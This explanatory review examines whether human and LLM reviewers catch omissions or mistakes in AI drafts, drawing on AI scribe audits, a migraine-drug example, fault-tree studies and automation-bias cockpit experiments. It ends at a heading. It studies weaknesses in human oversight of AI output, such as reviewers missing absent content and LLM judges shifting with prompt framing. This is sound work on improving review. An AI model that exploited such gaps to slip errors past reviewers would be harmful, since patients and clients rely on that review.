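# Omissions and mistakes in AI output: which do human reviewers notice?

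## What counts as an omission and what counts as a mistake

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many texts that people used to write, including document summaries, notes of medical consultations, legal filings and computer code. In most of these uses, a person is supposed to read the draft before it takes effect. A doctor signs the note, a lawyer certifies the filing, and a programmer approves the code. This review protects people only to the extent that the reader notices what is wrong.

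A mistake is something false or faulty in a draft, such as an incorrect dose or a court case that never existed. An omission is something the draft should contain but doesn't, such as a warning, a key finding or a security check. Researchers disagree about whether human reviewers miss omissions more often. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal what it lacks, even in principle. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught both at roughly the same rate. Part of the difficulty is that omissions and mistakes are harder to tell apart than they seem.

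### The two definitions

A mistake, or error of commission, is something wrong in the output. It can be a false statement in a summary or clinical note, or a faulty line of code in a program. In medical advice, it is the recommendation of an inappropriate action, as *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses the term. Many researchers call some or all of these mistakes "hallucinations". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) repeats a common division of hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain.

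Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew the line slightly differently. They called a mistake an inaccuracy if the original note held the correct value and a hallucination if it did not. One AI summary gave a positive result for a bedside examination that the doctor had recorded as negative, which is an inaccuracy. Another inserted the word "headache" where someone had blacked out the original text to protect the patient's privacy, which is a hallucination.

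An error of omission is something the output should contain, given its purpose and its source, but does not. Wu and colleagues count an appropriate medical action missing from the advice as an omission. In a program, an omission is a missing step that the program needs. Applying this definition requires a standard for what the output should contain.

### An omission exists only against a standard

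The simplest standard is to count anything in the source that is missing from the output as an omission. This works for translation, which has to carry over everything in the original, but not for summaries, which are meant to leave things out. Reiter makes this contrast in *Dont ignore omissions!* and concludes that the test for most generated text is whether it contains the key content for the reader's purpose; including unimportant material may even make the text less useful. The GPT-4 summaries of emergency department notes were about 235 words long, compared with about 800 for the original notes, yet the reviewing doctors found no clinically relevant omission in 53% of them.

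Because what counts as an omission depends on purpose, researchers who study the same sort of text can define omissions differently. Williams and colleagues counted any information that the reviewer considered relevant and could not find in the summary. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which covers instructions for patients leaving hospital, uses a narrower definition, in which the missing information must appear in the reference text and be necessary for safe and effective care. Fox and colleagues asked whether facts from a consultation transcript appear in the note, and they acknowledge that a concise note may legitimately leave some out.

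Wu and colleagues were judging advice, so they had no single source text to compare it against. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases for how far benefit outweighed harm, and the research team scored the AI advice against those ratings. Mistakes lower the advice's precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and omissions lower its recall, the share of appropriate actions that it includes. An empty answer contains no mistakes, but when Wu and colleagues scored one for comparison, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

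For code, the standard is a specification, a statement of what the program must do, but written specifications are rarely complete. Someone who asks for a page that displays invoices will probably not add that customers must see only their own, because any competent programmer would assume it. Part of the standard for code is therefore professional custom, and a reviewer who does not know the custom cannot check the program against it.

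For these reasons, some researchers treat mistakes as matters of fact and omissions as matters of opinion. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes hallucinations as objective and omissions as "matters of judgment". There is some evidence for this view. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although the two comparisons used different pairs of models and different items. Much of the judgement can therefore be written down in advance. Doctors also disagreed less than one might expect. In the emergency department study, two reviewers agreed at first reading in 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies and 91.9% of those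 about omissions. Raw percentages run high when errors are rare, so both figures may overstate how well the reviewers agreed.

Identifying mistakes can take judgement too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion audit, put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes (programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note) and had AI models propose and then verify errors of every kind. On a sample of 1,295 proposed errors, one model upheld 9.3% when told to refute anything it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing, with nothing else in the set-up changed. The audit's full verification panel, a strict one, upheld 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. That fits the idea that omissions depend more on judgement, but the panel upheld even fewer, 4.5%,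 of one kind of proposed mistake, in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. The division here is between proposed errors that a reviewer can settle by looking at the text and those that need a view of what the note was entitled to contain. Most omissions and some mistakes are in the second, harder group.

### An invented example

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system to summarise a twelve-page report on a trial of zelprimide, a fictional migraine drug that narrows blood vessels.

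> The trial enrolled 600 adults with chronic migraine and gave half of them zelprimide and half a placebo. After twelve weeks, migraine days per month had fallen by 6.4 on zelprimide and by 2.6 on placebo. Serious side effects were rare in both groups.

In the trial report, the fall on zelprimide is 4.6 days, so the summary contains a mistake. According to the report, the trial also excluded people with heart disease, and its safety results do not extend to them. The summary leaves this out, which is an omission for a doctor about to prescribe the drug but probably not for a journalist counting how many migraine drugs are in trials.

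A reader who has only the summary has almost no chance of noticing either error. The figure of 6.4 is plausible and consistent with the text around it. If the summary had given a fall of 64 days per month, any reader could have caught the mistake, because no month is that long. The missing caveat cannot contradict anything in the summary, but a reader who knows that trials always exclude some people might wonder why the summary lists no exclusions.

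A reader who has the trial report can easily catch the wrong number by comparing it with the figure in the results. The missing caveat is harder to catch because the reader has to go through the report and decide whether each item belonged in the summary. The report might list fifteen groups of excluded patients, along with dropout figures and funding, and the summary is right to leave out nearly all of that. A reader without medical training could see the line about heart disease in the report and still pass over it.

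Expert knowledge can make an omission easier to catch than a mistake. A headache specialist without the report might find 6.4 a little high, but perhaps not high enough to query. The same specialist would expect a heart warning for any drug that narrows blood vessels, and could notice immediately that it was missing.

Williams argues that nothing in a legal draft shows what is missing, and that the only way to find it is to redo the work. That goes too far for omissions an expert can anticipate, but it is right about facts peculiar to the source. No amount of training would lead a reader to expect, for example, that one hospital's results dropped out of the analysis because a refrigerator had failed. The argument is also stronger in law than in summarising. A summary has one source document, whereas a legal brief is judged against every controlling decision a court might apply, and a lawyer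 can check that a cited case exists far more easily than that no important case is missing.

### Borderline cases

Some errors can be counted as either omissions or mistakes. The most common is the dropped qualifier, where the summary leaves out a limit or condition and so makes a broader claim than the source supports. Suppose the invented report contained the sentence "zelprimide was safe for adults with chronic migraine and no heart disease", and the summary kept only the words up to "migraine". Every word kept comes from the source, and the shortened sentence is true of the people in the trial, but without the condition it is misleading about adults with migraine who also have heart disease.

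People drop qualifiers too. Fox and colleagues audited notes that clinicians had written for published sets of consultations and found "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as a definite diagnosis.

One way to sort such cases is by how the reviewer would fix them. An error is an omission if the reviewer would only need to add words, and a mistake if the reviewer would have to replace or delete something. By this test, the dropped qualifier is an omission. A physician's example in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* is clearly a mistake, because the AI summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". An entry in the scribe audit is also a mistake, because it records a heart tracing as performed when the patient still had to arrange it.

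The test does not settle every case. In another consultation from the audit, the clinician prescribed up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded 500mg up to four times daily. This could be a missing "two tablets" or a wrong dose. In a further case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit this into any published category of scribe error. The clinician had mentioned the thumb splint, so it was not a fabrication, but the note left out the retraction.

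A fact can also be missing from one section of a note but present in another, as when an allergy is left out of the allergy section but mentioned in a sentence about last winter's infection. In a check of 40 proposed omissions that the audit's panel had rejected, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This rule is defensible, but a doctor who reads only the allergy section would still miss the allergy, so it would also be reasonable to count such cases as omissions.

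In code, the hard case is a missing check that makes the program do the wrong thing. The program behind the invoice page looks up the invoice number in the web address and displays that invoice without confirming that it belongs to the customer who is asking. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address can read a stranger's bill. Every line in the program is correct and the fix is to add a check, so the error is an omission. But a reviewer who runs the program and tries the changed address sees a wrong result, while one who only reads the code has to notice that the check is missing. Whether participants could run the program therefore matters in any experiment on code review.

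### Errors in the output and errors by the operator

Research on automation uses "omission" and "commission" differently, to describe errors by the human operator. This research began with aids such as cockpit monitors and alarm systems. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for the American space agency NASA, defines an omission error as a person's failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error as following the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary information. Calling these operator omission errors and operator commission errors helps distinguish them from errors in AI output. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms and cites evidence that the bias persists with newer AI tools.

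In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) connect each operator error to a failure of the aid. Complying with a false alarm is an operator commission error, while assuming all is well because the aid gave no alert, when it has missed something, is an operator omission error. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* showed the same pattern, missing errors when the software gave no alert and acting on false alerts.

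With a simple alarm, a missing output leads to a missing action, and a false output leads to a wrong action. Generated text doesn't always follow this pattern, because leaving out a sentence can lead a person to do something harmful. The table uses more variations on the invented drug.

| | Operator omission error (the doctor fails to act because nothing prompted it) | Operator commission error (the doctor follows wrong advice) |
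|---|---|---|
| Omission in the output | The summary lacks the heart caveat, and the doctor does not ask about the patient's heart. | The summary recommends the drug for all adults with migraine, without the caveat, and the doctor prescribes it to a patient with heart disease. |
| Mistake in the output | The summary contains a false statement that patients need no blood tests, and the doctor orders none. | The summary has double the correct dose, and the doctor prescribes it. |

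Evidence that people make more operator omission errors than operator commission errors therefore doesn't by itself show that they overlook more omissions in text. Omission bias in moral psychology is also a different concept. It is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act.

### Counting what reviewers find

To learn what reviewers notice, researchers need to know which errors a text or program contains, so they often plant the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues, for instance, planted omissions by deleting a named fact from a verified clinical note, and mistakes by adding or altering one.

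The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a reviewer reports. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free items that the reviewer reports as faulty, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. If a reviewer reads 50 summaries with an omission and 50 without, and reports something missing in 20 of the first group and 15 of the second, the detection rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. That is only slightly better than flagging summaries at random.

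False alarms are harder to define for omissions than for mistakes. If a reviewer of the zelprimide summary asks for the funding source, whether that counts as a false alarm again depends on the standard. The same problem arose in the scribe audit with errors of all kinds. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 13 proposed errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures, although reporting them would have counted as raising false alarms under the panel's standard.

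A reviewer can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that checks the output of the first. Either can work from an open question, such as whether anything is missing, or from a presence check, a closed question about whether one named item appears in the output, such as "Does the summary mention that the trial excluded people with heart disease?" A presence check is much easier to answer than an open question, but someone must first know to ask about that item.

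Finally, the errors reviewers can find depend on whether they have the source. A reviewer with the zelprimide report can in principle find both errors. A reviewer without it can only check the summary for internal consistency and against outside knowledge, so some errors are impossible to detect. A low detection rate in an experiment that withholds the source may therefore reflect what reviewers could have known and be a poor measure of how carefully they read.

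## Why missing things may be harder to notice

Reviewers usually go through what a draft contains. They can check a wrong statement by judging what is on the page, but to find an omission they have to think of the missing item themselves. This is the structural argument that omissions are harder to review than mistakes. In the zelprimide summary, for example, the doctor could look up the wrong figure of 6.4, but had to think of the heart caveat before noticing that it was missing.

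This argument doesn't mean that mistakes are easy to catch. A reviewer has to suspect that the 6.4 is wrong or routinely check every figure, and a hurried reviewer will do neither. The argument implies only that someone who checks every statement in a draft against a reliable source will find the mistakes but may still miss every omission.

### Why checking every entry does not establish completeness

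Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the argument most precisely in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. Their paper is about language models that write answer keys, word lists and software tests, but this part of the reasoning applies to any reviewer, human or machine. They suppose that the reviewer has a helper who always answers correctly when asked whether a named item belongs in the set, and they ask what the reviewer can then establish.

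Suppose an AI system lists 12 of the 1,000 medicines a hospital stocks as interacting with zelprimide. Ten entries are right, two are wrong, and four medicines are missing. The reviewer can ask a pharmacologist who knows every interaction 100 questions, each about one medicine. Asking about the 12 listed medicines is enough to find both wrong entries. That leaves 88 questions for the 988 unlisted medicines, and a reviewer who picked 88 of them at random would miss all four omissions about 69% of the time. Even a reviewer who found all four could not rule out a fifth, because 900 medicines would remain unchecked.

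In the paper's notation, *V* is the set of all candidates (the 1,000 medicines), *Ŝ* is the drafted list and *S\** is the correct list. Mistakes are items in *Ŝ* but not in *S\**, and omissions are items in *S\** but not in *Ŝ*. The proof compares two possible versions of *S\** that agree about every item on the drafted list but differ about something off it. Unless the reviewer asks about an item on which the two versions differ, every answer will be the same whichever version is correct, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the drafted list is complete. This holds as long as the reviewer can ask fewer questions than there are unlisted candidates and has no independent information about how many items the correct list has or what it covers.

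Chen and colleagues say this proves only that no reviewer in this position can certify that nothing is missing. A reviewer could still notice omissions, because real reviewers do not pick their questions at random. A pharmacist, for example, would ask first about other drugs that narrow blood vessels and might find all four omissions in a dozen questions, but would still have no guarantee that nothing else was missing.

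Omissions are also easier to notice when the reviewer knows how many items the correct list contains. If the manufacturer states that 14 medicines interact with zelprimide, a reviewer who has confirmed 10 knows that four are missing, though not which four. Sometimes the draft itself contains this information. A summary may refer to three trial groups but describe only two, or instructions may skip from step 3 to step 5. A reader can notice these omissions without checking the source or knowing what is missing.

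A reviewer who only deletes entries can raise a draft's precision but not its recall. In the medicines example, ten of the draft's 12 entries are correct (83% precision), and the draft includes ten of the 14 correct medicines (71% recall). Deleting the two wrong entries raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 71%. Repeating the review cannot raise recall, and accidentally deleting a correct entry lowers it. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of review shifts the remaining errors towards omissions. Reviewers can also add material, so the conclusion best fits those who go down a list checking whether each entry is correct.

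### Whether reviewing the output can ever be enough

Williams makes the stronger claim that reviewing a legal draft cannot reveal what it lacks. This is too strong where an expert can anticipate the omission. Williams cites a New York judge who identified "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division, as a major problem with AI-generated filings. A judge who applies those decisions every week could notice the gap without repeating the research, although the judge might equally have learned of it from an opposing lawyer's brief.

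The claim works much better as a statement about what a signature can guarantee. A lawyer who reads a draft attentively may notice one missing case and still have no basis for promising that no others are missing. On this reading, Williams agrees with Chen and colleagues, and the disagreement with anyone who trusts expert readers is smaller than the wording suggests.

The rules that Williams analyses vary in how well they address omissions. Under New York's model court rule, AI-assisted filings need careful review, and signers must rule out fabricated or fictitious material, which a lawyer can do by looking up each citation. The New York City Bar Association comes closer to addressing omissions when it advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, because that means redoing some of the work.

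### What a source or a list changes

Both arguments are strongest when the missing item could come from anywhere. In the medicines example, the reviewer needed 12 questions to check the draft and 988 more to establish that it was complete. A source document limits the possible omissions, usually to a number the reviewer can check. A twelve-page trial report might contain 300 statements, and a patient reader can get through them all.

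Williams makes a similar distinction between generated documents and technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed collection of documents into those relevant to a lawsuit and the rest. Because the collection is fixed, lawyers can measure recall, for instance by sampling the documents the software rejected and counting the relevant ones. Williams argues that a generated legal document has no such collection to check against. An AI summary of a single report does have a fixed source, so researchers can measure its recall similarly once they have settled which statements matter.

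When reviewers have the source, then, omissions differ from mistakes largely in how much effort they take to find. The emergency department notes described earlier were over three times as long as their summaries, so a reader looking for omissions had over three times as much text to read as one checking the summary's statements. The difference in effort is probably smaller than that, because checking a statement also means finding the right place in the note. But it could be larger, because a reader looking for omissions must also judge whether each missing statement belonged in the summary.

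A list of required items removes most of that judgement. If the hospital has an official list of the 14 interacting medicines, the reviewer can look for each one in the draft and will find all four omissions in 14 steps. This is recognition, like the presence check defined earlier, and the structural argument barely applies to it. The step can still go wrong in practice. Chen and colleagues showed an AI reviewer every candidate and the rule for choosing among them, and it restored missing items hardly more often than it made unneeded additions.

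However, whoever writes the list can also miss things. In *Facts vs. Fears*, a paper on how people perceive risk, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) collect cases in which experts failed to think of a way that a system could break down. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran too close together. The plant would have passed a checklist that covered only whether each cooling system was present and working. A good list helps reviewers find the omissions its author anticipated, but it may make them less inclined to look for others.

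### Learning and searching when the clue is an absence

The structural argument is about how many things a reviewer would have to consider, but people may also be bad at using an absence even when it is easy to see. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied the feature-positive effect, in which animals and people learn to tell two things apart more easily when the correct one has an extra feature than when it lacks a feature the other has.

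Researchers first found the effect in pigeons. A pigeon can learn to peck at a lighted key when a black dot appears on it and to leave the key alone otherwise. If the rule is reversed, so that pecking brings food only when the dot is absent, the pigeon learns far less well. The two tasks use the same pair of displays and differ only in which one earns food.

A psychology teaching page, *Concepts*, describes a classroom exercise in which students see pairs of number displays, choose the "correct" one and learn at once whether they were right. When the correct display is the one that contains a 4, the vast majority work out the rule within ten trials. When the correct display is the one that lacks a particular feature, they almost certainly will not work out the rule within 20. The exercise is not a controlled experiment, but it matches published research on adults. Newman, Wolff and Hearst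 (1980), in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*, showed students sets of three-letter strings and pointed out the special string in each set. Students needed about 34 sets to discover the rule when the special string was the only one with a T, and no student discovered it when the special string was the only one without a T.

The structural argument may explain part of this result. A string of three different letters contains three letters and lacks 23, so someone testing rules about which letters are present has far fewer to try. The difficulty would then come from the number of possible guesses, not from any special blindness to absence. The students in the second group could also have compared the strings in a set and seen what all the others had in common, but evidently they did not think to.

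People show a similar effect when they search for shapes, a task with no rule to learn. Viewers asked to find the one circle with a line through it take about the same time however many plain circles surround it. When the target is the one plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle adds to the time, as if viewers had to inspect them one by one. The missing line takes longer to find even though viewers know exactly what they are looking for.

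But the advantage reverses when the missing part leaves a visible trace. A circle with a gap is easy to find among complete circles, while a complete circle is hard to find among circles with gaps. Viewers respond to the gap as though it were a feature. Documents contain both kinds of omission. An empty box beside "Allergies" on a form is like the circle with a gap. A prose summary that never mentions allergies is like the plain circle among the crossed ones, because nothing in it looks unfinished.

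### Fault trees with missing branches

The best-known experiment on omissions from something like a document used a fault tree for cars that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to set out everything that could cause a failure, with a branch for each group of causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people's estimates depended on how the tree was drawn, partly by leaving branches out. Their 1980 paper gives the design and the main results.

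The full tree had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh category for all other problems. One group of college students saw this tree. A second group saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category. Everyone also read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

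If the students who saw a shortened tree had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved its share into "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of students who saw the full tree to calculate how large that category should have been. They later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the missing branches | "Other" as they estimated it |
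|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students should have raised "other" by 39 percentage points but raised it by only about six. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% of failures to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Slovic and colleagues sum this up as "out of sight, out of mind."

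They also describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but by their own figures the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have made, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree. The mechanics were compared in groups of only 16 and 13, so this could be chance, but later work suggests that it wasn't. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people with more and less knowledge of the subject and found that the more knowledgeable were more accurate and less biased, though even they did not adjust completely for what was missing. Expertise therefore reduces the neglect without eliminating it. This fits the structural argument, since experts can think of more of the missing items themselves.

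Researchers disagree about why people adjust so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause the tree doesn't name comes to mind less easily. The ambiguity explanation is that the labels are vague enough for people to put a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as counting a starter motor fault as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the causes that matter. To test these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's supposed origin was, and separately asked people to think of causes themselves.

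With AI drafts, these explanations would call for different remedies. If availability is the cause, a reviewer may do better by thinking for a few minutes before reading the draft. If credibility is the cause, the reviewer's opinion of the AI system matters, and a well-organised summary could do harm by looking as if its writer knew what to include. Ambiguity is partly a flaw in the method. Someone who counts the starter motor under "battery" hasn't forgotten it, so some of the apparent neglect in the table may be a difference over labels.

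### Feeling informed without the full facts

The fault-tree participants had a box for what was missing. Consumer researchers have studied the more usual case, in which people form an opinion from a partial description without being told it is partial. David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes, who began studying this with colleagues in the early 1990s, call the result omission neglect. People who read a short list of a product's good points tend to form nearly as firm a view of it as a fuller description would justify. People neglect omissions less when they know the type of product well, or when they can see what is missing by comparing the description with a fuller one of a rival product. A reviewer who reads two AI summaries of the same report can make a similar comparison, which isn't possible with only one summary.

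*The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people feel less well informed when they are missing half the arguments. More than 1,200 Americans read an article about a school that was running out of water and had to decide whether to merge with another school or stay as it was. Some read arguments for both options. Others, without knowing it, read only the arguments for merging or only those for staying separate. The people with half the arguments felt about as well informed as the people with all of them, and most recommended the option their version favoured.

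Some of those participants then read the arguments they had missed, and their recommendations afterwards were close to those of people who had read the whole article from the start. This counts against the more pessimistic idea that a first impression from incomplete information is hard to undo. The problem was that the participants hadn't realized they needed the missing information. A doctor who feels well informed after reading an AI summary may likewise see no reason to open the report.

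### From the laboratory to document review

None of these experiments involved reviewing a document for errors, though some come closer than others. In the feature-positive experiments, participants had to discover an unknown rule from feedback, whereas a doctor reviewing a note on a patient with chest pain already knows that it should mention the patient's heart tracing. The effect may therefore apply more to learning what matters in an unfamiliar kind of document than to checking a familiar one. The searches for circles with and without lines are closer to document review in that viewers knew their target, but each display was a set of near-identical shapes. These experiments also measured how long the search took, and a reader who takes longer over an omission may still find it.

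The fault trees look more like a working document, but the participants estimated percentages rather than looking for errors in them. The percentage they gave to "all other problems" is an indirect measure of what they noticed. Someone could know that the ignition system is missing from the tree and still give that category too small a number, or give it a large number without being able to name a single missing cause. The participants also had no complete tree to compare with theirs, so they were in the position of a doctor who has the summary but not the report.

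The evidence for an asymmetry has a larger gap. Neither shortened tree contained a false branch, such as a claim that worn tyres stop an engine from starting, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught a mistake more often than they allowed for an omission. The same is true of the work on omission neglect and of the school article study, which tested missing arguments but not false ones. These studies are good evidence that people underrate what they have not been shown, but they don't measure how often people miss mistakes, and people accept plenty of false statements too. Only the work on features and shapes compares presence with absence directly, and its materials are the least like a page of prose.

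Professional reviewers also have long experience of one kind of document, which most of these participants lacked. A radiologist who has read thousands of reports knows the usual order of the findings, and may notice a missing section as viewers notice a gap in a circle. The mechanics in the fault-tree study knew cars and still allowed for less than half of what was missing, which is a reason not to rely on experience too much. But knowing how cars fail is different from knowing what a fault tree normally contains, and the mechanics had no experience of checking such trees for a living.

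## Omission and commission errors in automation bias experiments

Researchers studying automated aids have counted both kinds of human error in the same people, which most of the psychology experiments above did not do. They usually build an aid that sometimes fails to report a problem and sometimes gives wrong advice, then count how often people make an error in each case. These are the operator's errors, as defined earlier, so the results apply only indirectly to document review.

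### Where the pair comes from

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting faults. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how this automation affected flight crews. They suspected that equipment meant to remove human error would also create new kinds of error. They counted operators' omission and commission errors, which correspond to an alarm staying silent when there is a problem and sounding when there is none.

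Later writers use the term "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to over-reliance on AI systems in general. This includes believing a misleading summary, where no alarm is involved.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

The experiment that established omission and commission errors used 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft symbol passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 of these events over eight short flights. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that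 the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six of them, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

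The trade publication Aviation Today gives the same three percentages for the version that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to the discussion in Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid responded to 65% of the unannounced events, but the average in the same report implies 59%. The 65% is probably the figure for the wrong instructions.

People went wrong more often when the aid misled them than when it was silent, the opposite of what one would expect if absences were always harder to notice. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because Skitka's team scored unannounced events leniently, counting any button press, even the wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed. Students without an aid gave the correct response to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events, yet by the lenient standard they noticed 97% of the six events that the aid failed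 to announce to other students. Stricter scoring would have raised the omission rate, perhaps by a lot.

The commission rate also has no comparison group, because a student without an aid cannot follow bad advice from one. So although the experiment shows that the aid caused most of the omission errors, it cannot show in the same way how much worse the aid made people at rejecting false information.

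Students still did better overall with the aid, scoring 88.7 over all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, students who had it gave about 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for those who didn't. Relying on the aid hurt performance mainly on the 12 events where it failed.

### Pilots and two-person crews

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, because students taking part for course credit may not care much about a simulated aircraft. They gave the pilots flight scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that there were five other signs of a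 fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right procedure and did not follow it, so knowing what to check is not enough. But an engine fire is an emergency, and people may obey a fire warning more readily than a note about a drug dose. A test with a single false warning also doesn't show how pilots compare on events that the equipment missed.

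In the study published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls, and the co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The automated aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to how often participants missed those events or followed those instructions.

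| Who took part | Unannounced events missed | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students with an aid | 41% | 65% |
| 40 students without an aid | 3% | Not applicable |
| 144 students with an aid, alone or in pairs | 31% | 54% |

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, another was told they must, and a third learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. None of the training significantly changed the number of missed events. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect on either kind of error. Many AI products carry a similar line asking users to check the output.

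The structural argument may explain why training reduced only commission errors. With a wrong instruction, the person has a particular moment to check and a particular gauge to look at. When the automation gives no alert, the person can catch the problem only by continually scanning everything. The result could also be statistical, because about half of the crews missed no events, which left less room for training to show an improvement.

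### Attention as a common cause

Researchers have two main explanations for commission errors. People may see that the evidence contradicts the computer and follow the computer anyway, or they may never properly take in the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested which of these happens.

In one experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could click on the system's readings to check the diagnosis before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked the student what the readings had been.

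Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings.

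Eleven people is a small sample, but the team's first experiment had a similar result. In that experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. For anyone auditing reviewers, a log showing that a doctor opened the source document is therefore weak evidence that the doctor compared it with the summary.

Manzey and colleagues take these results as support for Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 model, which traces most automation bias to attention. When an aid works reliably, people gradually give less attention to the underlying information. If the aid then misses a problem, nobody is watching the gauge that shows it, which leads to an operator omission error. If the aid gives wrong advice, the person checks the gauge carelessly or not at all, which leads to an operator commission error.

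In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the monitoring made more of both omission and commission errors, which offers some support for a common cause. However, Manzey and colleagues tested only wrong diagnoses, so their evidence about omission errors is indirect. The training result suggests that the two errors may need different remedies even if they share a cause.

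Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Only two of the 44 students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start accepted the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, one early failure lowered trust so much that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students' checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students without the early failure.

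### Misses and false alarms

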